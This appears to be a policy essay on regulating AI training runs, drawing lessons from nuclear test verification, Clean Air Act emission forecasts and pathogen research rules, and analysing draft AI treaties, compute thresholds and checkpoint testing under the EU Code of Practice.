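These rights began far below the 150-kiloton limit. A test planned at 50 kilotons would have to produce three times its planned yield to break the treaty, so an ordinary prediction error could not put an unmeasured test over the limit. The European rule for AI has no such margin, because the duty to notify begins at the threshold itself.

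The Protocol also anticipated most of the ways to manipulate a declaration:

| Possible evasion | The Protocol's answer |
|---|---|
| Declaring every test as small | In each of the first five years, if fewer than two tests had planned yields above 50 kilotons, the other country could measure two of the largest anyway; from the sixth year, one |
| Raising the planned yield late | Immediate notice of a change to above 50 kilotons, and a wait of at least 180 days if the other country then chose to carry out checks |
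| Splitting one test into several | Explosions within a circle two kilometres across and a tenth of a second counted as one test, with their yields added together |
| Calling a weapon test peaceful | Every nuclear explosion at a test site counted as a weapon test |
| Postponing a small test that the other country had chosen to measure | The right to measure it carried over to the next year, on top of that year's other rights |

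The 180-day wait is the most useful of these for AI law. A country that declared 45 kilotons and later wanted 60 could lose half a year, so it had a strong reason to declare the higher figure from the start. The European notice rule imposes no such delay on a developer that extends a training run.

These rules look well designed but have little practical record, because the Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990 and the treaty did not enter into force until that December.

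### Forecasting a power plant's pollution

The US Clean Air Act lets a company forecast its own emissions and start building without waiting for anyone to approve the forecast. Under the act's New Source Review programme, a company needs a permit before it builds a large new source of pollution. The owner of an older plant needs one only for a "major modification", a change that would significantly increase emissions. For sulfur dioxide or nitrogen oxides, a rise of 40 tons a year is significant. A permit requires the owner to install modern pollution controls, which can cost more than a billion dollars.

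Until 1992, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared a plant's current emissions with the most it could emit after the change. A federal appeals court rejected this test for power plants in 1990 because it assumed that they would run continuously. The present test uses the emissions a company expects. Scott Pruitt (2017), in *New Source Review Preconstruction Permitting Requirements*, a memorandum he wrote as head of the EPA, describes the calculation:

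projected increase = projected emissions − baseline emissions − excluded emissions

Projected emissions are the highest annual figure the company expects in any of the five years after the work, or ten years for some projects that add capacity. The company must consider all relevant information, including its own highest forecasts of business activity. The baseline comes from 24 consecutive months before the work. The company can exclude emissions that the old equipment could have produced and that are unrelated to the project. These usually come from growing demand for electricity, so lawyers call this the demand growth exclusion.

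Suppose a plant emits 1,000 tons of sulfur dioxide a year and the company expects it to emit 1,065 after the work, with 40 tons of the rise due to demand. Those 40 tons are excluded, so the projected increase is 25 tons and the company needs no permit. But because 25 tons is more than half of the significant amount, the company has to report its calculation to the authority and monitor its emissions for at least five years. If it attributes 55 tons to demand, the projected increase falls to 10 tons and it only has to keep a record. Excluding more emissions can therefore leave a company with fewer duties, even though the largest exclusions most need checking.

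If the project causes a significant increase in actual emissions, it counts as a major modification whatever the company projected. The company can then face fines and have to install the controls in a second round of construction.

### DTE Energy and the forecast of zero

In March 2010 DTE Energy began a $65 million overhaul of a coal-fired unit in Monroe, Michigan. The day before, it told the state that it expected yearly emissions to rise by 3,701 tons of sulfur dioxide and 4,096 tons of nitrogen oxides, each about a hundred times the amount that counts as significant. It attributed the entire rise to demand growth, so its projected increase from the overhaul was zero. The state took no action, but the EPA sued. A trial court dismissed the case as premature because nobody yet had a full year of emissions data.

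The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed this in *United States v. DTE Energy Co* (2013). The majority held that the EPA can act against a company that breaks the rules for making a projection, for example by using a threshold of 400 tons instead of 40, even before any results exist. But the majority wrote that the EPA may not "second-guess" projections, because companies would then effectively need approval before building. Schoonover (2015), in a paper also titled *United States v. DTE Energy Co*, called the decision flawed and read it as allowing only narrow procedural challenges.

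Judge Batchelder dissented. She argued that if the EPA can ask a court to stop construction over a disputed forecast, companies in effect need prior approval. DTE's lawyers said that the unit's emissions had fallen in 2011, and she saw no point in litigating a forecast of no increase that had proved correct.

The trial court ruled for DTE again, and the Sixth Circuit reversed it again in *USA v. DTE Energy Co* (2017). Judge Daughtrey's lead opinion found that DTE had offered no facts to support its exclusion. Breakdowns had kept the unit idle almost 20 percent of the time, and the overhaul would let it run at least 12 more days a year, so the expected increase was related to the work. When the EPA reran DTE's own computer model, the model predicted falling demand.

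The three judges wrote separately and disagreed about how closely the EPA may examine a projection. But they all accepted that, after the 2013 decision, later emissions data were irrelevant to whether DTE had made its projection properly. A company can therefore break the law by forecasting carelessly, even if the forecast turns out to be right. This rule is sensible because, if a regulator punished only bad results, companies that expected to be lucky would have no reason to forecast carefully.

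The EPA later chose not to use most of this power. In a memorandum issued eleven months after the second decision, Pruitt said the agency would not second-guess projections unless they contained a clear error, such as the wrong threshold. It would generally sue only if actual emissions rose significantly. The Justice Department later applied the memorandum to the Monroe claim as a matter of prosecutorial discretion. President Biden's EPA head withdrew the policy in December 2022. In *EPA revokes Trump-era air permitting policy*, Reilly (2022) wrote that the policy had "effectively dropped enforcement" of a key part of the programme.

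Lee Zeldin reinstated the policy on 15 September 2025 in *EPA Policy on Enforceability and Use of the Actual-to-Projected-Actual Applicability Test* (2025), and it appears to be still in force. Morgan Lewis' *EPA Plans to Restore Policy Preventing ‘Second Guessing’ of Emissions Estimates* (2025) reports that Zeldin announced the change, meant to help data centre construction, at a White House meeting on AI.

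This policy relies almost entirely on later measurement, but a company could keep emissions down until monitoring ends, because the EPA presumes that the work did not cause any increase that comes more than five years later. The 2013 majority thought this tactic unlikely to succeed, since the EPA can rebut the presumption and sue whenever it can trace an increase to the project. But tracing a cause becomes harder with time, particularly if the company has kept few records.

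### Predicting what an experiment will produce

Pathogen research is closer to AI training because the regulator cares about what the finished product can do. In May 2024 the US government issued a policy on federally funded experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous. The main test was whether an experiment was "reasonably anticipated" to produce certain outcomes, such as a virus that spreads more easily or resists treatment. One category covered work with listed agents. Another covered pathogens that could cause a pandemic and required the funding department to review the work before it began. Researchers made the first assessment themselves and had to reassess the project as results came in.

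The policy defined an outcome as "reasonably anticipated" if experts in the field would generally expect it to occur with non-trivial likelihood. Researchers could therefore ignore results that were technically possible but highly unlikely. This is an objective standard, like constructive knowledge in the European notice rule.

An earlier dispute shows that a duty to report unexpected results can leave room for disagreement about whether it was met, even when it has a numerical trigger. A grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) required EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that studied bat coronaviruses with a laboratory in Wuhan, to report immediately if a modified virus grew ten times more than the original. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that mice infected with one modified virus had unexpectedly become sicker than those infected with the original, and that EcoHealth had failed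 to report this right away. EcoHealth replied that it had included the data in a 2018 progress report.

President Trump ordered a replacement for the 2024 policy in May 2025, just as it was due to take effect, and suspended funding for the riskiest work. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), covers any biological agent instead of relying on lists, and prohibits funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". This means work that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility, and could seriously harm society. The definition combines a test of purpose, a test of results and a forecast, so a project can become ineligible for funding because of an outcome that nobody intended or expected.

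Research that only has the potential for such an outcome can receive funding after an independent board review, which should take no more than 90 days. The policy defines potential in almost the same words as the 2024 policy used for "reasonably anticipated". Research with a non-trivial chance of the outcome is therefore reviewed, while research with a substantial risk of it is banned, which fits the principle that heavier duties need a higher probability. But the policy doesn't separately define "substantial risk", and Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* warns institutions that they will need defensible procedures for distinguishing the two.

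Researchers have to state in writing whether their proposal falls into either category. Each year the board may audit a random sample of up to 25 percent of the negative answers. If work under way may meet the definition of dangerous research, the researcher has to stop it immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. A researcher who fails to "recognize and report" an unexpected result can lose current funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. Getting such a result is not itself penalized, so researchers still have a reason to report it.

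Scientists have objected mainly to the advance test. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the vague wording will cause confusion. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, says researchers find it hard to judge beforehand whether an experiment is prohibited. It also says that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Guidance from the funding agencies may settle some of these cases, but one passage of the policy gives them 120 days to issue it and another gives them 180. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) says the policy is expected to take effect in mid-November.

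### Four shared devices and their limits for AI

| Device | Nuclear tests | Power plants | Pathogen research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned value | Planned yield | Projected emissions | Expected outcome, stated in writing |
| Tolerance | One or two slight, unintended breaches a year | Increases too small to be significant | None for a prohibited outcome |
| Right to measure | Sensors and inspectors, depending on the planned yield | Emissions records for five or ten years | Yearly reviews of approved projects and random audits |
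| Duty to report surprises | Immediate notice of changed plans; consultations on request after a breach | Report of a significant increase that differs from the projection | Immediate halt and notice within 24 hours |

A law on AI training could copy all four devices, but it should not extend the nuclear tolerance for exceeding the limit to compute. An explosion happens too fast for anyone to stop it at 150 kilotons. Training compute accumulates over weeks and the developer can track it, so a developer that exceeds the threshold has usually decided to continue. Capability is more like explosive yield, because it can surprise even an honest developer.

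AI training is also harder to measure. Seismometers can detect a large underground explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but a training run produces no comparable signal. The Protocol's 200-day notice period would not suit AI either, because it is longer than most training runs.

The most important difference is that a training run leaves behind a working model. A test of 170 kilotons gives its designers useful data, but they still need nuclear material and factories to build more bombs. If a training run produces an unexpectedly dangerous model, anyone with access to the file can copy it and run it on suitable chips. If a law forgave one or two such surprises a year, the models would remain in use or could be stolen, and consulting afterwards would not bring back the copies.

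A modified virus can also multiply outside its makers' control, so the pathogen policy is the better precedent for unexpected capabilities. A legislature could still excuse an honest developer from fines for a wrong forecast, but it should not let the developer continue training, copying or using the model until someone has examined it.

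## How would a treaty on AI approve training runs in advance?

No treaty in force limits AI training runs or requires one government to declare them to another, and no government text published in 2026 appears to propose such a requirement. The closest diplomatic step came in late September, when the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which describe an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" and don't mention training runs.

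Even the incident channel needs more work. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other, the consultant Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aims of the talks were preventing misunderstandings, sharing ways of testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and alerting each other to serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. President Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

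American legislators have gone further, but only for their own country. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes two bills introduced in September 2026 that would stop training runs of at least 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would need government authorization to develop such models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, also includes a policy of seeking international agreements but doesn't describe how those agreements would treat a training run. Both bills are in committee.

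The most detailed rules for approving runs internationally come from outside government, in a draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. They concede that the political will for it does not exist and call many of its numbers guesses. The draft would put the United States and China in charge, as the first two members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body would receive filings, monitor runs and maintain the technical rules, and either country could veto the body's decisions.

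### Article II: what counts as a run

The draft's mechanism-based definition of a training run expressly covers reinforcement learning, self-play, training in planned stages, and large searches for the best settings if they update a model's parameters. Three thresholds then determine what follows:

| Compute in the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| Above 10²² and up to 10²⁴ | Report, approval and monitoring |
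| Post-training above 10²³ | Banned |
| Any training above 10²⁴ | Banned |

The lowest threshold matches a separate rule on hardware in Article V, which requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be in a declared, monitored facility. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest allowed outside monitoring, cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster, using 8-bit numbers at half its peak speed, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where runs need approval, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where they are banned.

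The draft also prevents developers from lowering their count by choosing a different number format. They must count the higher of the operations actually performed and the equivalent in 16-bit operations, so an 8-bit operation counts as a full operation.

The lower limit for post-training is aimed at models that already exist. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. A treaty cannot realistically stop people from using those copies, but it can stop them from making large improvements. All training on a model that predates the agreement therefore counts as post-training. The wording also covers new models, which this purpose does not require. A developer could lawfully pre-train a new model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP but could not pre-train one with 5 × 10²³ FLOP and then post-train it with 2 × 10²³, although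 the second model would use less compute in total.

### Article IV: what the developer files

Before a run above 10²² FLOP starts, the country where it will take place must send the technical body all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total compute. The body's staff may inspect the data at the training site, under supervision and with a log of what they open. If they don't get enough access, they can refuse the run for that reason alone.

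Inspectors also check that the code uses only methods on a list of approved techniques, the AI Technique Whitelist. The draft also restricts research on better algorithms because they would weaken a compute limit, and an unfamiliar method in training code would be evidence of forbidden research. The list is a convenient test because inspectors can compare code with it before the run starts.

The mandatory part of the filing contains no forecast of capability. Scher and colleagues use compute only because they consider such forecasts unreliable, and their draft takes capability into account later. The technical body can ask for checkpoints at any time, as well as the finished model. If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it can pause that run or a whole class of runs until it considers them safe. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, published in May 2026, the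 technical body can also test new models under Article XIII and use the results to update the thresholds.

### Approval by silence or by signature

A second version of the same article, *Article IV*, is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same compute limits and a similar filing requirement, but a different way of approving training runs.

| | Scher and colleagues | *Article IV* |
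|---|---|---|
| Who approves | American and Chinese inspectors at the site, both in writing | An international agency, the ISIA |
| No answer | The run cannot start | Approval after 30 days, unless the agency asks for more time |
| Limit on delay | None | None, but countries can appeal against excessive delay |
| Approved techniques | Only those on the list | No list |
| Who learns about the run | The technical body, which informs the United States and China | Only the agency, unless it finds a violation |
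| Exceptions | The technical body, subject to veto | Two-thirds of the Executive Council |

Under approval by silence, a run may start before anyone has read the code. Suppose the agency can review 20 filings a month and receives 50. It must either let 30 through unreviewed or send 30 notices asking for more time. A developer could try to hide a risky plan by filing many harmless ones alongside it. A pause order would not reliably correct the mistake, because the agency may issue one only when monitoring indicates a worrying capability or behaviour, not on the basis of the filing alone.

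A cautious agency would probably ask for more time in every case, since extensions are unlimited and have no downside for the agency. The 30-day limit would then protect developers only if the agency failed to ask for an extension.

Requiring written approval prevents filings from going unread, but it gives two rivals, the United States and China, control over each other's research. Either country's inspector can refuse a run or demand changes, and the draft doesn't require inspectors to give reasons or decide by a deadline. Other countries also need both approvals but have no inspector of their own. A hospital in Brazil, for example, would need signatures from both Washington and Beijing to train a model with 5 × 10²² FLOP.

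Delaying a signature can be as effective as refusing to sign. At 40 percent utilisation, 2,000 H100s would perform 10²⁴ operations in less than 15 days. Leaving them idle for 30 days would cost about $2.9 million at $2 per chip-hour, twice as much as the run itself. The draft's dispute procedure offers little help, because the Executive Council arbitrates, and the country that refused to sign has a seat on the Council and can block any decision.

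Each country could retaliate by blocking the other's runs. That threat would discourage some abuse, but it would not restrain a country that cared more about stopping its rival's runs than about its own.

Explicit approval still fits the draft better. If one dangerous run could be catastrophic, as the draft assumes, missing a run would do far more harm than delaying one, so an inspector's silence should not count as permission. To limit abuse, the treaty could list the permitted grounds for refusal, such as an unapproved technique, insufficient access or a compute total above the limit. If an inspector had not answered after 30 days, a panel from other member countries could decide, and the run would stay on hold until it did. The United States and China might not accept this, since it would weaken their veto. They might more easily accept a duty to give written reasons and publish the number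 of refusals, which would at least reveal any pattern in the refusals.

### Would a hundred small runs count as one?

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, just under the reporting threshold, saves the weights and starts another run of the same size from them. After a hundred such runs, the total is 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP. If the runs count separately, the developer never has to report anything. If they count as one run, the developer needed approval, and two more runs would bring the total to 1.01 × 10²⁴ FLOP and make the whole project illegal.

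On 16 H100s, the hundred runs would take about two years. In a large data centre with 20,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation, each run would take 21 minutes and all hundred would take less than a day and a half. Inspectors already monitor data centres of this size, but Article IV allows runs below the threshold "without oversight or approval", so the developer could argue that the inspectors had no grounds to object.

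The draft doesn't explicitly say whether to add the runs together, but some of its wording supports doing so. It defines a training run as any "computational process" that optimises an AI's parameters, and a process can continue after an interruption. The definition also mentions self-play and staged training, both of which consist of many rounds.

Other wording in the treaty supports counting them separately. The treaty defines post-training as "a training run executed after a model's pre-training", so two rounds of training on the same model can be two runs. Article V forbids countries to break up chip clusters to avoid the rules or rotate chips among sites to defeat monitoring, but Article IV has no such language about runs. A developer's lawyer could argue that the drafters knew how to prohibit splitting and chose not to prohibit it for runs.

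Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, parties must interpret a treaty in good faith and in light of its purpose. So if a developer plans a hundred consecutive runs together, all on the same weights, they should count as one run. This is less certain if the developer decided on each run only after seeing the results of the previous one.

Parallel runs are harder still. A developer could place 16 H100s at each of a hundred sites, for about $50 million, train a separate model at each in just over a week, and then merge the weights. The definition refers to "an AI's parameters", in the singular, but there are a hundred AIs until the merger. Article V bars using these unmonitored chips for "prohibited training", but whether the training is prohibited depends on whether the runs count as one. The article also treats chips as a single cluster if they are networked to work together,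 though this may not apply if the sites exchange nothing until the end.

The same gap exists at the upper limit. A new model could use 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP in pre-training and 9.5 × 10²² FLOP in post-training. Neither amount exceeds its own limit, but they total 1.045 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The treaty could close most of this gap by including in a run's compute all the compute used to produce the weights it starts from or merges. The European Commission already counts existing weights in this way. Without an exception, however, this rule would ban a student from making any adjustment to DeepSeek-R1, an open model trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP before the treaty. For models that predate the treaty, the count should therefore start when the treaty enters into force and have its own limit of 10²³ FLOP. Developers would also have to pass on the running total with the weights, so that the next person knew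 how much more compute they could use. A hundred unrelated models that nobody merges would still, rightly, count separately.

### Changes during the run

Developers often adjust a run after it starts, and the technical body can approve a set of small modifications in advance. The developer then only has to report each modification when making it. The draft does not define "small" or set out a procedure for larger changes, which presumably need new approval because the inspectors approved particular code.

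Small changes can add up to a large one. If the approved set allowed the developer to extend the run by 5 percent at a time, twenty extensions would multiply its compute by 2.65. The treaty should require every change to be measured against the original filing instead of the latest version.

The compute estimate has a similar weakness, because the draft describes it only as an estimate. After inspectors approve a run estimated at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the developer could continue to 8 × 10²³ without crossing another threshold. It would be better to treat the estimate as a ceiling and require the developer to stop at a checkpoint and ask for approval again before exceeding it.

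The rules can also change during a run. If the head of the technical body sees a security risk, he or she can change the compute thresholds immediately for 30 days, after which the change needs the Executive Council's approval. A run approved at 5 × 10²³ FLOP could therefore become illegal halfway through. The draft has no transitional rule for such runs. An amendment should require the developer to pause the run and keep the latest checkpoint, rather than delete it, until the council decides, because the council might reject the change.

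### Exceptions for safe purposes

The technical body may make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its head considers safe. An exception can presume approval for a medium-sized run or allow one above 10²⁴ FLOP. These exceptions let useful work continue, but they make approval depend on a run's purpose again. A model trained on all medical literature, plus enough ordinary text to interpret it, may be a general language model even if its developer calls it medical technology.

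The exceptions would be safer if they depended on things an inspector could see in the filing. For example, a medical exception might cover models that take scans as input and produce only a diagnosis from a fixed list. Each exception should have its own compute ceiling and an expiry date. The two-thirds vote in the other version would offer no extra flexibility while the council had only two members, because both would still have to agree.

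### Runs discovered above the limit

A developer that plans a run of 8 × 10²¹ FLOP has nothing to report. If it later extends the run to 3 × 10²² FLOP, it can no longer report it "prior to initiation". Both versions cover such cases with a clause on discovered runs. A country that discovers a run above the thresholds must report it and, if it is still going, halt it. The run may resume only with the international body's approval.

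This is a sensible fallback, but the clause doesn't say whether the "designated thresholds" are the reporting threshold, the bans or both. If they include the bans, the wording on resumption suggests that the technical body could let a forbidden run continue. In the version with inspectors, the clause also mentions only the technical body's approval, so a developer caught training without permission might need fewer approvals than one that had asked. Resumption should require everything that a new filing requires, and a run above the ban threshold should not resume unless an exception covers it.

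Because the clause applies only to runs that a government "discovers", governments benefit from not looking. Article IV separately forbids them to permit runs above the bans, but a government could say that it never knew. Adding runs that it "should have discovered" from chip records and electricity use would cover constructive knowledge, as the European notice rule does. The clause does not require the country to lock away the model from a finished run, but it should, because such a run can no longer be halted.

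The draft also needs to treat honest mistakes better. It presumes that unauthorized development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence, which could include a university group that miscounted its compute and reached 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. Exempting developers that promptly report their own errors from this presumption would give such groups a reason to come forward.

### Showing the plan to a rival

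An American company that filed a training run would be showing its code to Chinese inspectors, and a Chinese company would be showing its code to American ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. Inspectors may not remove data or storage devices from the site, and the safeguards are meant to protect trade secrets, health records, bank data and classified material. But an inspector who understands a clever training method can still remember it after leaving.

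The list of approved techniques reduces this risk, since a lawful run should contain no new algorithms to steal. Some of the risk remains, because a company that wanted a new technique added would have to explain it to the body that maintains the list, where both governments have a veto.

The other version protects secrets better, because the agency keeps declared runs confidential unless it finds a violation. But the United States and China must trust the agency's staff, because neither country could check a declared run for itself. As a compromise, both countries could examine a checking program in advance and then run it on the code at the training site. The program would report only whether the techniques were on the list and whether the compute estimate was consistent with the code. This would work for routine filings, though someone would still have to read any code the program could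 not classify.

Secrecy is already an obstacle to much smaller commitments. Triolo told VOA that even the planned incident channel would last only if the two governments found a way to protect sensitive information.

### A treaty that caps compute without inspectors

An earlier draft by the policy researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil has the same upper limit but leaves more to national governments. It bans AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must show that they follow appropriate regulations and safeguards, such as outside audits, risk assessments and predictions of dangerous capabilities. No foreign inspector has to approve a run. Member countries would review the upper threshold at least once a year and negotiate the creation of an international agency later.

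Miotti and Wasil's treaty handles split projects better. Its thresholds apply to the compute "required to develop" a system, so a hundred runs that produced one system would naturally count together. It also depends less on the declaration, because it requires every country to prepare and test a plan for stopping a run before or immediately after it crosses the upper limit.

The earlier text is cruder in other respects. It bans possessing and using systems above 10²⁴ FLOP as well as developing them, which would outlaw the 50 to 100 existing models that the MIRI draft leaves in use. It also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Developers now do most large-scale training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a literal reader could argue that none of those operations count. MIRI's rule of taking the higher count would fix this. A government that preferred national regulators to foreign inspectors could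 reasonably start from Miotti and Wasil's treaty, but it would have to write the approval procedure itself.

### The case against asking first

The Trump administration rejects mandatory licensing even before a model's release, and critics warn that slower development could make the United States less competitive, according to The Standard. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, takes a middle position. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that his 30 November 2026 outline for legislation includes mandatory risk assessments before training and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model is used to help build its successor. But he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

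This objection is strong against a country that restricts only itself. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. If each country can detect the other's secret runs, the objection is weaker against a treaty that binds both, because the rival has to stop too.

Advance approval controls only the runs that someone files, so the draft treaty depends heavily on its rules for registering chips, tracking new ones from the factory and inspecting suspicious sites. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 H100s are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about those with 1,000. Under the assumptions they use for 16 chips, a run on 1,000 hidden H100s would pass the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than 12 days and reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about four months.

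A more modest agreement could come first. On the path MIRI sets out, the United States and China would begin by tracking chips at home and sharing limited information. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. An advance notice could state a run's start date, location and compute ceiling, without any code or data. Neither country could use these notices to stop a dangerous run, but each could compare the other's notices with what its own intelligence services observed.

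Even this would go beyond what the two governments have agreed to. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate.

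## What can tests during a run catch, and what do they miss?

An inspector who has to approve a run in advance can read the code and the compute estimate, but has no model to examine. A law can instead let the run start on the developer's declaration and require tests of checkpoints along the way. If a test shows that the model has reached a set loss or capability, the developer takes on stricter duties. The MIRI draft allows for this, since its technical body can ask for checkpoints at any time. The trigger then depends on a measurement instead of a forecast, and the rest of the run can still be stopped.

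Suppose the imaginary company that planned a writing assistant and ended up training an autonomous programmer is subject to a law whose trigger is solving 50 percent of a set of programming problems. Before starting, the company writes down when it will test, for example each time the compute doubles. At each test point it saves a checkpoint and copies it, so that the run can continue while testers work on the copy. The testers try to bring out everything the copy can do, which researchers call elicitation. They may fine-tune it on similar tasks, improve its instructions, give it tools or let it make many attempts. They then compare the result with the trigger. The August checkpoint solved 20 percent of the problems, so the run continues. If a later one solves 52 percent, the company has to pause the run, store the checkpoint securely and do whatever the law requires next, such as improving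 its security or getting an authority's consent.

A loss trigger needs hardly any of this, because the training software already calculates the loss at every step. But the company's training loss barely changed after August, while its model's programming score more than tripled. Loss is more useful as a signal for extra testing. If it falls faster than the developer forecast, the developer should run the next capability test early.

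### Trigger points in the EU Code of Practice

The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) already contains a version of this scheme. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups that drafted the chapter. Providers of the most capable models can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements.

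A provider that signs the Code has to write a framework that describes and justifies its "trigger points", the times during the model's life when it will run lighter tests. It can define them by time, training compute or stage of development, or by changes in who can use the model and with what tools. The lighter tests may be automated and don't have to meet the Code's standards of scientific rigour. Depending on the results, the provider has to broaden its assessment or carry out a full one. Otherwise, a full assessment is due only before release and at certain updates afterwards.

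For risks such as cyberattacks, the framework must also define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The provider may continue developing the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If it can foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, it must act before continuing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers choose how much risk to accept, but cannot adjust that level just before a release because they must define the tiers in advance.

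The Code sets no interval between tests. A provider could propose a single trigger point at the end of pre-training, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, would have to argue that this was inadequate. The testing schedule can also be completed too late. A provider signing for the first time has four weeks after notifying the Commission to complete the framework that contains it, and can give that notice up to two weeks after it knows that its model will cross the compute threshold. That allows six weeks in total, almost three times as long as 20,000 H100 chips need to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

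The AI Office may not learn the result of a test during the run until the model's release, when the provider has to submit a report, unless it asks earlier. A better rule would require providers to submit the test schedule with the first notice and to report within a few days whenever a test result reaches a new tier.

Companies can go beyond the Code's minimum. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, includes trigger points for both full and lighter evaluations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both the AI Act and California's SB 53, applies its risk assessment to models that the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. That wording may exclude checkpoints that haven't been deployed.

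### How far a run can pass its trigger

The first company policies spaced their tests by increases in effective compute. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a test after every fourfold increase, and in its 2024 policy Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, required tests at least every twofold increase, according to a forum summary titled *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*.

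Suppose a developer tests a model after an amount of compute C and again when the total has grown by a factor k, to kC. If the model crosses the trigger just after the first test, nobody finds out until the second. By then the developer has done kC − C of training past the trigger, which as a share of the total is

(kC − C) / kC = 1 − 1/k

A developer that tests each time training compute grows fourfold can use 75 percent of a run's compute between the last two tests. In a 90-day run at constant speed, it might test on day 22 and not again until day 90.

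| Growth in compute between tests (k) | Largest share of training past the trigger | Average share | Tests needed over a hundredfold rise | Extra compute to prepare the copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 53% | 3 | 2% |
| 4 | 75% | 46% | 4 | 3% |
| 2 | 50% | 28% | 7 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 18% | 12 | 20% |
| 1.25 | 20% | 10% | 21 | 40% |

The average assumes the model is equally likely to cross the trigger during any doubling of compute. The last column assumes that preparing each copy, for example by fine-tuning it, takes a tenth of the compute used up to that point. If a run ends at a total compute of T and tests are spaced by a factor of k, the earlier tests come at T/k, T/k² and so on. These amounts add up to at most T/(k − 1), so preparation takes at most 0.1/(k − 1) of the run's compute. Moving from fourfold to twofold steps therefore adds fairly little compute, but very close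 spacing adds much more.

The companies also measured their steps from the last model tested. Under a fourfold rule, a developer could train a new model with three times the effective compute of that model without having to test it during the run, though it would still have to test before release.

Testing also takes time. The Code of Practice says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most full evaluations. Suppose a developer tests at every doubling, and its model crosses the trigger on day 23 of the 90-day run, just after a test. The next test starts on day 45. If the run continues during the four weeks of evaluation, the result arrives on day 73, when more than two-thirds of the training done so far will have taken place after the model crossed the trigger.

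Pausing the run until the testers finish can be expensive. Leaving 20,000 H100s idle for four weeks would cost about $27 million at $2 per chip-hour, almost twice the $14 million that the same chips cost for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Running light tests often, and a full evaluation only when a result comes close to the trigger, is a reasonable compromise, so it makes sense that the Code combines the two.

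A safety margin also reduces the overshoot. The developer sets an alert far enough below the trigger that the model should not get from one to the other before the next test. If the programming score rises by 8 points with each doubling of compute, it can rise by 16 points between tests when the developer tests at every fourfold increase in compute, and by 8 when it tests at every doubling. With a trigger at 50, the alert would have to be at 34 in the first case and 42 in the second. A wider margin causes more false alarms, since a model that would have finished at 40 sets off an alert at 34 but not one at 42. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025) quotes a Google DeepMind policy of this kind, in which the company's governance bodies review the response once a model reaches an "alert threshold". The Code also requires a margin, to allow for later improvements, weak elicitation and safeguards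 that fail, but it doesn't give a figure.

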